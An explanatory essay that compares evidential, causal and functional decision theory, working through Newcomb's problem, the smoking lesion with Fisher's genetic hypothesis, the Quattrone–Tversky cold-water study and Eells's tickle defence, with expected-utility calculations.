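# Death in Damascus and the Smoking Lesion as Tests of Causal, Evidential and Functional Decision Theory

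## Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when she can't be certain what her options will lead to. Most decision theorists broadly agree that she should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause.

In the smoking lesion, a thought experiment Brian Skyrms described in 1980, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who doesn't know whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. In Death in Damascus, a tale that Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned into a decision problem in 1978, Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will go there to collect him. The man must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Philosophers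 have used these cases against the two established rival theories, the smoking lesion against evidential decision theory (EDT) and Death in Damascus against causal decision theory (CDT). The inventors of a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), claim that it gets both cases right.

### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that she will pass an exam is 90% confident of it. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will come about.

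The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies this to a student deciding whether to study. She likes passing and having fun, and her utilities and credences are as follows.

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| She doesn't study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

Studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6. She should therefore study, though the margin is small.

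Because studying makes her more likely to pass, she can't conclude that she should put the books away just because she would rather have had fun whether she passes (5 rather than 1) or fails (−2 rather than −8). The credences in the top row have to differ from those in the bottom row, since she needs the probability of passing *if* she studies and the probability of passing *if* she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that evidential and causal theorists disagree about how to read that "if".

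### One sum, three sets of weights

In the exam case the reading hardly matters, because studying is a sign that she will pass and also helps her pass. It matters in a version where studying has no effect on anyone's mark. In this version, some students have an aptitude, which they can't detect in themselves, that makes them inclined to study and good at exams. The aptitude is a *common cause* of studying and passing, which makes them correlated although neither causes the other. A coin of unknown bias works in the same way. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, because the bias affects both, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

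Suppose half of all students have the aptitude, and that 90% of those with it pass, compared with 20% of those without it. Suppose also that almost everyone with the aptitude studies and almost nobody else does. The student's credence that she will pass is then still about 0.9 given that she studies and about 0.2 given that she doesn't. If she uses those numbers, she studies, as before. But studying can't give her the aptitude. If she has no idea whether she has it, her credence that she would pass is 0.55 whether or not she studies. With 0.55 in both rows, studying is worth −3.05 and not studying is worth 1.85.

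An evidential decision theorist uses 0.9 and 0.2, while a causal decision theorist uses 0.55 in both cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, puts all three theories in the same notation. Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world, *u(a, s)* is the utility of the outcome when the agent does *a* in state *s*, and *P* gives her credences. Σ sums over all the states, and the agent picks the act with the highest total.

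- EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
- CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)
- FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) · u(a, s)

The three theories differ only in the weight they give each state. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. Under CDT, she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Under FDT, she chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

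The weight in EDT, P(s | a), is an ordinary conditional probability. It equals her credence that *s* and *a* are both true divided by her credence that *a* is true. It reflects every correlation between act and state, whatever the source. It is undefined when she is certain that she won't do *a*, because the divisor is then zero, so EDT can compare two acts only if she gives each a nonzero credence.

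The "do" in CDT's formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a *causal graph*, called G in the formulas, a diagram with a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the changed exam story, one arrow runs from aptitude to studying and another from aptitude to passing, but none runs from studying to passing. To work out P(pass | do(study)), the agent sets the studying node to "yes" and updates only the nodes she can reach by following arrows out of it. This amounts to cutting the arrows that lead *into* the act and then updating as usual. With the arrow from aptitude cut, studying is no longer evidence of aptitude, and the probability of passing stays at 0.55. In the original story there is an arrow from studying to passing, so the operation preserves the difference between 0.9 and 0.2.

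Pearl's graphs are one way to formulate CDT. Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to study, I would pass". Skyrms and David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about which things the agent can influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and the graphs make the step to FDT easy to see.

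FDT's formula applies the same operator to a different node, FDT(P,G), which stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when she feeds it her credences P and her graph G. The graph has arrows from this node to her act and to anything else that depends on the procedure's output. She sets the node's value directly and lets the changes spread from there. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." If nothing in the world depends on the procedure except through the act, the two interventions give the same answer.

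### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use an example about calculators to show how something could depend on a decision procedure without depending causally on the act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees one of them display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. Some doubt remains because a stray cosmic ray might have upset one of the circuits. The calculators agree because they compute the same function, even if their designs differ.

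Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two things that compute the same function, so that a different output of the function would change both. They distinguish it from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator displays, her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively.

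Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators don't need a common cause to agree. All calculators on Earth share some history, but two civilisations at opposite ends of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. Yudkowsky and Soares stay neutral on what a function is. They require only that an agent who imagines deciding differently also imagines a change in whatever computes the same decision. This means supposing that a fixed function gives an output it logically can't give, and they concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

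### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case for separating the theories, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The case features a *predictor*, a being that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before she makes it.

The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing, and has since gone away. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money, so dollars can stand in for utilities.

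| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT evaluates each choice using the probability that box B is full given that choice. If she one-boxes, the box is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure, but give $990,000 in the same calculation for FDT.) With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

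An agent who follows CDT draws a graph in which her predisposition causes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. No arrow leads from her act to the box, so intervening on the act doesn't change her credence *p* that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Two-boxing therefore *causally dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it gives a better outcome in every state that the acts do not causally affect. If she knows that she reasons in this way, she will expect the predictor to know it too. She will then take both boxes even though she thinks box B is almost certainly empty.

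Under FDT, the agent's graph has an arrow from her decision procedure to her act. It has another from the procedure to the prediction, because a reliable predictor must somehow have worked out what the procedure would output. The box is full with probability 0.99 if the procedure is set to "one-box" and 0.01 if it is set to "two-box". The expected totals are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box.

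A natural objection is that this agent, once she works out that she will one-box, should be 99% sure that the million is there and should take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this objection relies on CDT's way of imagining alternatives. On their view, when she considers taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, in which case the predictor would have forecast it and the box would probably be empty. This doesn't require her choice to send a signal back in time. They give the same answer to the argument from causal dominance, which compares acts while holding the prediction fixed. They think this is like imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same. A causal decision theorist will reply that it is right to hold the prediction fixed because it has already been made. The dominance argument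 therefore can't settle the dispute, since anyone it persuades has already accepted CDT's account of what to hold fixed.

That appeal is not the only argument for two-boxing. A friend who has seen inside box B and wants you to get as much money as possible would advise you to take both boxes, whether B is full or empty. You already know what she would say, so you may as well follow her advice without hearing it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* credits Nozick with this argument. I struggle to see how a one-boxer could find it entirely unpersuasive.

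One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Two-boxers accept these figures but compare one-boxers with people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people in economy but didn't become rich by flying business class. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor put in front of them, and each could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

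Lewis (1988, first published 1981) gave the complaint against EDT its best-known form in *Causal decision theory*. He wrote that in Newcomb problems, a theory that leaves out causes commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". One-boxing would be good news because it indicates that the million is there, but it does not put the million there. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, spells out the charge: EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

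Skyrms noticed a case in which the charge is almost literally true. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in box B unless she pays $100,000. An agent who follows EDT would pay, because she can then expect to end up with $890,000. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever they were, and people who take both boxes can expect only $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow FDT never pay to avoid information in this way, because they would leave the $1,000 behind even if they could see the million in box B.

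Newcomb's predictor is hypothetical, but the same payoffs can arise without her. Suppose two people who reason alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. For each person, the other's choice takes the place of the prediction. CDT agents defect. EDT agents cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the other person will too, and FDT agents cooperate because the other person is running the same procedure.

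### Who holds which theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT, and Arif Ahmed has defended the theory more recently. CDT grew out of a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. Gibbard and Harper developed Stalnaker's suggestion in print, and Skyrms, Howard Sobel, Lewis and James Joyce each produced their own versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed FDT. They acknowledge similar ideas in earlier work by Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier, among others.

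The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. These percentages are a poor guide to how many people hold each theory. For example, Ellery Eells defended EDT but argued that it leads to two-boxing once the agent reflects on her own beliefs and desires. Spohn has defended an unusual version of CDT that leads to one-boxing.

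### What a test case can show

Everyday decisions don't help much in choosing between the theories, because all three formulas give the same result when an act is correlated only with things it causes. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar choices can't settle the issue between EDT and CDT. The literature therefore uses many cases involving lesions and predictors, where an act is correlated with something it doesn't cause.

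A strange case refutes a decision theory only if an agent who follows the theory and has the beliefs stipulated in the case would choose the act in question, and if that act is irrational. Defenders can dispute either condition. Eells disputed the first in his treatment of Newcomb's problem, denying that EDT has the consequence others had attributed to it.

The participants judge whether an act is irrational by two standards that are easy to confuse. One is whether the act seems right on reflection. *Cheating Death in Damascus* mostly relies on this standard. Because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided, the paper does not treat it as decisive and looks instead for cases where nearly everyone would agree. Even in those cases, a theory can recommend the right act for a bad reason, and the paper accuses EDT of doing so.

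The other standard is how much agents who follow the theory earn on average when they face the problem repeatedly. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it, partly because they distrust intuitions, and they support that distrust with two cases. In the first, a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you are safe. In the second, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the two problems have the same structure. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the difference lies in what people value and not in how the story is told, since many people care about not cheating someone who saved their life but have no such objection to taking a second box.

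In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn $990,000 on average and two-boxers earn $11,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both numbers and still maintain that two-boxing is the rational act, because she rejects average earnings as a fair test of rationality.

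## The smoking lesion: smoking as a sign of cancer, not a cause

People disagree sharply about Newcomb's problem, so the fact that EDT recommends one-boxing is a weak objection to it. The smoking lesion is more useful to critics because it involves no predictor, and treating one's own act as evidence looks like a plain mistake there. Its central assumption, that smoking and lung cancer share a cause, began as a serious medical hypothesis.

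### Fisher's hypothesis about real cigarettes

Around 1950, the British researchers Austin Bradford Hill and Richard Doll compared about 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer to a similar number who were in hospital for other reasons. The cancer patients included more cigarette smokers and more heavy smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought this was far from proof that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) that when two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

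A randomised experiment would rule out the last two possibilities. Suppose researchers picked a thousand teenagers at random and banned them from ever smoking, and made another thousand smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. The random draw alone would determine who smoked, so neither a hidden disease nor a gene could explain a difference in cancer rates between the groups. Nobody can run that experiment, and Fisher didn't blame Hill and Doll for failing to. But it helps explain how an agent evaluates an act under CDT. Random assignment stops the usual causes of smoking from affecting who smokes, and Pearl's "do" operation does the same in a causal graph by cutting the arrows that lead into an act.

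In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) suggested that a person's genotype might be a common cause, influencing both whether he smokes and whether he gets cancer. As evidence, he offered the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. Among 51 pairs of identical twins, 33 had wholly similar habits and 12 (24%) had distinctly different ones. Among 31 fraternal pairs, 11 had wholly similar habits and 16 (about half) had distinctly different ones.

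These figures are some evidence that genes influence smoking. They don't show whether the same genes cause lung cancer, which Fisher expected but had not measured. Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, judged Fisher's analysis of the link between smoking and lung cancer flawed, and smoking does cause lung cancer. The thought experiment is therefore set in an imaginary world where Fisher was right.

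### From medicine to decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion to Skyrms in 1980, but Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem already contains a case of the same form. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them had a fatal hereditary disease and also a hereditary tendency to choose an intellectual life, and the other had neither. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be a sign that he will die of the disease, but it can't change who his father was. Nozick thought he should go to graduate school.

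Stalnaker used smoking as an example in the letter that gave rise to CDT, *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which he wrote on 21 May 1972. He imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations of the statistics linking smoking to cancer are equally likely. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that often inclines people to smoke, and the other is that smoking causes cancer. The man has no independent way to find out whether he has the temperament. Stalnaker held that he should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" rather than the conditional probability of cancer given that he smokes. When an act is merely evidence of a good state, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it.

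Gibbard and Harper were circulating a discussion paper on the subject by January 1976. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the published version, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), with the observation that the smoking case is Newcomb's problem with the names changed.

### What each act is worth

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion develop a lung cancer that is always fatal, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can't observe or control whether she has the lesion. She gains 1,000 units of utility by smoking, even if she dies soon, and 1,000,000 if she doesn't die of cancer.

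| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Refrain | 1,000,000 | 0 |

An agent who follows EDT needs the probability of cancer given each act, which depends on how strongly smoking correlates with the lesion. In the model Yudkowsky and Soares give her, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Her probability of cancer is then 0.99 if she smokes and 0.01 if she refrains. Smoking has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, and refraining has one of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, so she refrains.

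She would also refrain on far weaker evidence. Smoking is sure to give her 1,000, and each 0.001 increase in her probability of cancer lowers her expected value by 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining whenever smoking raises that probability by more than 0.001. Since her risk of cancer is 0.01 plus 0.98 times her credence in the lesion, EDT would recommend refraining even if the lesion were only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among non-smokers. If 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers had it, her risk would be 0.598 if she smoked and 0.402 if she refrained. Smoking would have an expected value of 403,000 and refraining 598,000.

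An agent who follows CDT has some credence *p* that she has the lesion. Smoking can't give her the lesion or take it away, so she uses the same *p* to evaluate smoking and not smoking.

- Smoke: 991,000 − 980,000*p*
- Refrain: 990,000 − 980,000*p*

Smoking is worth 1,000 more than refraining, whatever *p* is. For example, if she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the lesion, smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining is worth 500,000. Smoking causally dominates refraining, so she smokes.

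The case against EDT looks worse when we consider what the agent would do with more information. The lesion *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that once she knows whether she has the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she will get cancer. If a scan showed the lesion, EDT would value smoking at 11,000 and refraining at 10,000, so she would smoke. If the scan were clear, the values would be 991,000 and 990,000, and she would again smoke. A doctor who had seen the scan and wished her well would tell her to smoke, whatever it showed. She refrains only because she hasn't seen the scan, even though she knows in advance that either result would change her mind.

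CDT's verdict depends on her being almost certain that smoking is harmless. Suppose that, if smoking does cause cancer, it raises the risk by ten percentage points. Then a credence of just over 1% in that hypothesis is enough for a CDT agent to refrain, because 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. With these utilities, CDT tells Stalnaker's undecided man not to smoke unless the causal effect he fears is smaller than 0.2 percentage points. Fisher himself thought it perfectly rational to give up smoking "as a kind of insurance" against a danger one can't assess. Readers know that real cigarettes kill, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside entirely, so any reluctance to tell the agent to smoke may come from that knowledge rather than from sympathy with EDT.

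### Acting for the sake of a good sign

Few people seem to feel much of that reluctance. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that almost everyone thinks refraining from smoking is wrong in this case.

But people do sometimes behave like the agent who refrains. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, once before physical exercise and once after. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed they were in a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". The researchers told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. According to the student notes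 in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the cover story involved different types of heart, and half the students heard each version.

Keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't make anyone's heart healthier. Even so, the students' tolerance changed on the second trial in whichever direction they had been led to associate with a long life. PsyBlog reports that when the researchers asked afterwards, 29 of the 38 students denied changing their time on purpose and 9 admitted it.

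The denials weaken the experiment's support for EDT. A student who knows that he kept his arm in the water only to get a good result has little reason to read the result as a sign of good health. The abstract of *Effort denial in self-deception* describes a later experiment in which women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, while their own judgements of effort went in the opposite direction. It proposes that people divide their belief between two explanations of what they did, a free choice and something beyond their control, and shift the balance to suit themselves. If so, the behaviour depends on the person not quite seeing what she is doing, which makes it a poor standard of rational choice. Expectation may also account for part of the effect in the cold-water study, since a student who hears that healthy people last longer may find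 it easier to last longer.

Quattrone and Tversky ran a second experiment, on voting, with 315 students. Each student read one of two theories about which kind of voter determines the margin of victory. Only one theory let a student imagine that her voting could induce like-minded people to vote too. More students said they would vote after reading that theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

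The voting case is closer to the problem of the two people who reason alike in separate rooms than to the smoking lesion. If like-minded voters work through the same considerations in the same way, as they may, their choices depend on a shared procedure. No such procedure links how long a student keeps her arm in cold water to the condition of her heart. A defender of FDT could therefore approve of the students who decided to vote and still regard the cold-water students as confused. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions.

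### Newcomb's problem under other names

The smoking lesion is a problem for EDT independently of Newcomb's problem. Its similarity to Newcomb's problem also makes it a problem for one-boxers in general. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, turn one case into the other by replacing the labels.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposed to take one box | No lesion |
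| Predisposed to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Take box B only | Refrain |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Predictor forecast one-boxing | No cancer |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing | Cancer |
| Box B is full | The agent lives |
| Box B is empty | The agent dies |

The predictor's 99% accuracy becomes the 99% chance that someone's health matches her lesion status, and the visible $1,000 becomes the pleasure of smoking. The numbers stay the same, so EDT's totals are 990,000 and 11,000 in both problems.

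EDT uses only the agent's credences and utilities. These are identical in the two cases, so an EDT agent who takes one box must also refrain from smoking. CDT also uses a causal graph, which has the same structure in both cases. A background factor leads both to the act and to whatever determines whether the agent gets the million, and no arrow runs from the act to the million. A CDT agent who smokes must therefore take both boxes.

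Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper concluded from this that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Hardly anyone wants to defend refraining, so the choice favours two-boxing. James Joyce has defended CDT in roughly this way. He argues that refraining is clearly irrational and that one-boxing is irrational by analogy, because taking one box cannot fill it, just as refraining cannot remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a reasonable criticism of someone who both one-boxes and refrains.

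The analogy also causes trouble for the most popular argument for one-boxing, which is that one-boxers as a group leave richer than two-boxers. In the imaginary world of the lesion, non-smokers as a group live longer than smokers. Anyone who thinks the first fact is a reason to take one box has to explain why the second isn't a reason to avoid smoking.

One possible explanation is that we should look at how people fare when they adopt a policy for the problem, not at the statistics about smokers. Suppose half of all people have the lesion whichever policy they adopt, and everyone faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking decision. Their average results would be as follows.

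| Policy | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box and smoke | 11,000 | 501,000 | 512,000 |
| One-box and refrain | 990,000 | 500,000 | 1,490,000 |
| One-box and smoke | 990,000 | 501,000 | 1,491,000 |

A policy of refraining doesn't affect who has the lesion, so people who adopt it are no healthier than anyone else. They also do much worse than the 990,000 that EDT led them to expect, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this mismatch against the case itself. Gibbard and Harper's argument rules out the best policy. Measured by average earnings, the lesion does little damage to EDT, whose followers lose 1,000, while CDT's followers lose 979,000 in Newcomb's problem. But a causal decision theorist doesn't judge acts by average earnings. She objects to refraining because it sacrifices a benefit for nothing, however small that benefit is.

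### The two precommitments

An agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion needs some relevant difference between the two problems to avoid being arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares try to find one with an argument that Yudkowsky first gave in 2010. In it, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. The first forces her to take one box and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The second forces her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads.

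She would accept the first offer. Being bound to take one box causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing, which raises her expected payoff from 11,000 to 990,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 for it. She would refuse the second even if it were free, because being bound not to smoke would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her chances of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions, even though CDT gives matching advice once the agent faces them.

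The first commitment comes before the forecast and the second may come long after the lesion, but the argument doesn't depend on this difference in timing. Even a promise made on the agent's behalf before the lesion formed would leave her just as likely to develop it, because lesions don't form in response to what people are going to do. The predictor's forecast responds to the agent's predisposition, whereas the lesion influences the predisposition. The renaming hides this difference because it represents both the predisposition and the lesion as a background factor that the agent can't affect when she acts.

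A causal decision theorist can agree with all of this but say that the difference matters only before the forecast, when a commitment can still affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise to get from the commitments to the act. They state it when discussing the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where they say that if it is rational to commit yourself to something in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They say that Joyce and another causal decision theorist, Simon Burgess, reject this premise and accept that a rational agent may want to bind herself today against a choice that will be rational tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it implies that its followers should stop using it as soon as possible. On its own, the precommitment argument shows that it is consistent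 to one-box and to smoke, but not that someone standing in front of the boxes should take only one.

### FDT's graph for the lesion

Under FDT, the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's decision procedure to the forecast only because the predictor has a model of that procedure. The lesion contains no such model, so when an FDT agent imagines her procedure giving a different output, she has no reason to imagine a change in her arteries. Her graph therefore has no arrow from the procedure to the lesion or to the cancer.

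In the full model, the lesion affects what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares represent this with two utility functions. An agent with the lesion has U_S, which assigns smoking a value of 1,000. An agent without it has U_R, which is the same except that it assigns smoking a value of −1. An agent can't tell by introspection which function she has.

FDT's recommendation depends on the agent's utilities, so the utility functions U_S and U_R give rise to two decision procedures, the S-procedure and the R-procedure. The S-procedure's output determines what the agent does if she has the lesion, and the R-procedure's output determines what she does if she doesn't.

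Suppose an agent has the lesion, and so is running the S-procedure, but doesn't know it. Let *p* be her credence that she has the lesion and *q* her credence that the R-procedure would output "smoke". She compares what happens if she sets the S-procedure's output to "smoke" or to "refrain", neither of which changes *p*.

- Smoke: *p*(10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)
- Refrain: *p*(10,000) + (1 − *p*)(990,000 + 1,000*q*)

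The first part of each line covers the possibility that she has the lesion. Her 1% chance of avoiding cancer is then worth 10,000, and she gets another 1,000 if the S-procedure's output is "smoke". The second part covers the possibility that she doesn't have the lesion, where her 99% chance of avoiding cancer is worth 990,000. This part is the same in each line because the R-procedure then controls her act, so the S-procedure's output makes no difference. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × 1,000.

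This margin is smaller than the constant 1,000 under CDT. A CDT agent imagines changing the act itself, and smoking brings her pleasure whether or not she has the lesion. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of a procedure that controls her act only if she has the lesion. With *p* at 0.5, the FDT agent prefers smoking by 500.

The same method gives the opposite answer for someone without the lesion. She is running the R-procedure, and setting its output to "smoke" would lower her utility by 1 in the case where it controls her act, so she refrains. In a population of FDT agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The correlation in the story arises from the agents' rational choices, but it gives none of them a reason to refrain.

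The result depends on there being no arrow between the decision procedure and the lesion, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares put into the model by hand. Pearl has worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but they acknowledge that nobody has an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The assumption is easy to accept for an ordinary arterial lesion, because nothing in the artery computes what the agent will decide. It is harder to accept that an agent could weigh up smoking without knowing whether she likes it, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is contrived.

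## How the lesion makes people smoke: through a craving or through their reasoning

The smoking lesion counts against EDT only if an agent who follows EDT would refrain from smoking. She would refrain because smoking is a sign of the lesion. But the lesion is supposed to make people love smoking, and most people have some idea whether they would love a cigarette before they decide to light one. An agent who consults her own desires may therefore have evidence that she has the lesion before she acts. Whether smoking would then be further evidence depends on how the lesion leads to smoking, which the usual story leaves out.

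### The tickle defence

Suppose the lesion causes a craving for cigarettes and affects who smokes only through that craving. In a town of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion. The craving affects 450 of the people with the lesion and 50 of the people without it. Of the people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. The cancer risks and utilities are the standard ones for everyone.

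| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the craving and smokes | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Has the craving and refrains | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| No craving and smokes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| No craving and refrains | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The first case is a resident who knows these figures but does not know whether she has the craving. Of the town's 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the lesion, as do 130 (26%) of the 500 non-smokers. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.7352 if she smokes and 0.2648 if she refrains. The expected utility of smoking is 265,800 and that of refraining is 735,200, so under EDT she refrains.

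If she notices that she has the craving, she can ignore the bottom half of the table. Among people with the craving, 90% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have the lesion, so her probability of cancer is 0.892 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 109,000 and refraining is worth 108,000, so under EDT she smokes. If she notices that she doesn't have the craving, the figures are 893,000 and 892,000, so she smokes then too.

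This is the *tickle defence* of EDT, the argument that an agent who notices her own desires no longer gets evidence about the lesion from her act. The "tickle" is the craving, or anything else she can detect in herself that has the same effect. Eells developed the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) and a 1984 paper, and Ahmed endorsed it for the smoking lesion in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

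In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) sets out Eells's reasoning as a short derivation. Let *T* describe the agent's beliefs and desires, and let *C* be the common cause (the lesion), *A* the act of smoking, and *S* the state she cares about (cancer).

1. Given her beliefs and desires, the lesion makes no further difference to whether she smokes, so P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C). In the town, both are 0.8 for someone with the craving.
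2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1. She can therefore drop *T* from both sides, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). In the town, both are 0.9.
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). In the town, both are 0.892.

On this argument, her knowledge of her own desires screens off smoking from cancer. A scan that revealed the lesion would also do this, but she can learn her desires by introspection.

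The first step needs the most support, and Eells argued for it from decision theory itself. Both EDT and CDT treat acts as the product of beliefs and desires, so a hidden cause can affect a rational person's act only by affecting what she believes or wants. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists this among the key ideas of his defence and adds that the agent must know it about herself. The second step requires self-knowledge. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells as writing that EDT gives correct prescriptions to someone who appropriately "monitors" her deliberation, for example by knowing what her beliefs and desires are. Eells relied on the full description of those beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle", so she needn't feel anything as distinct as a craving.

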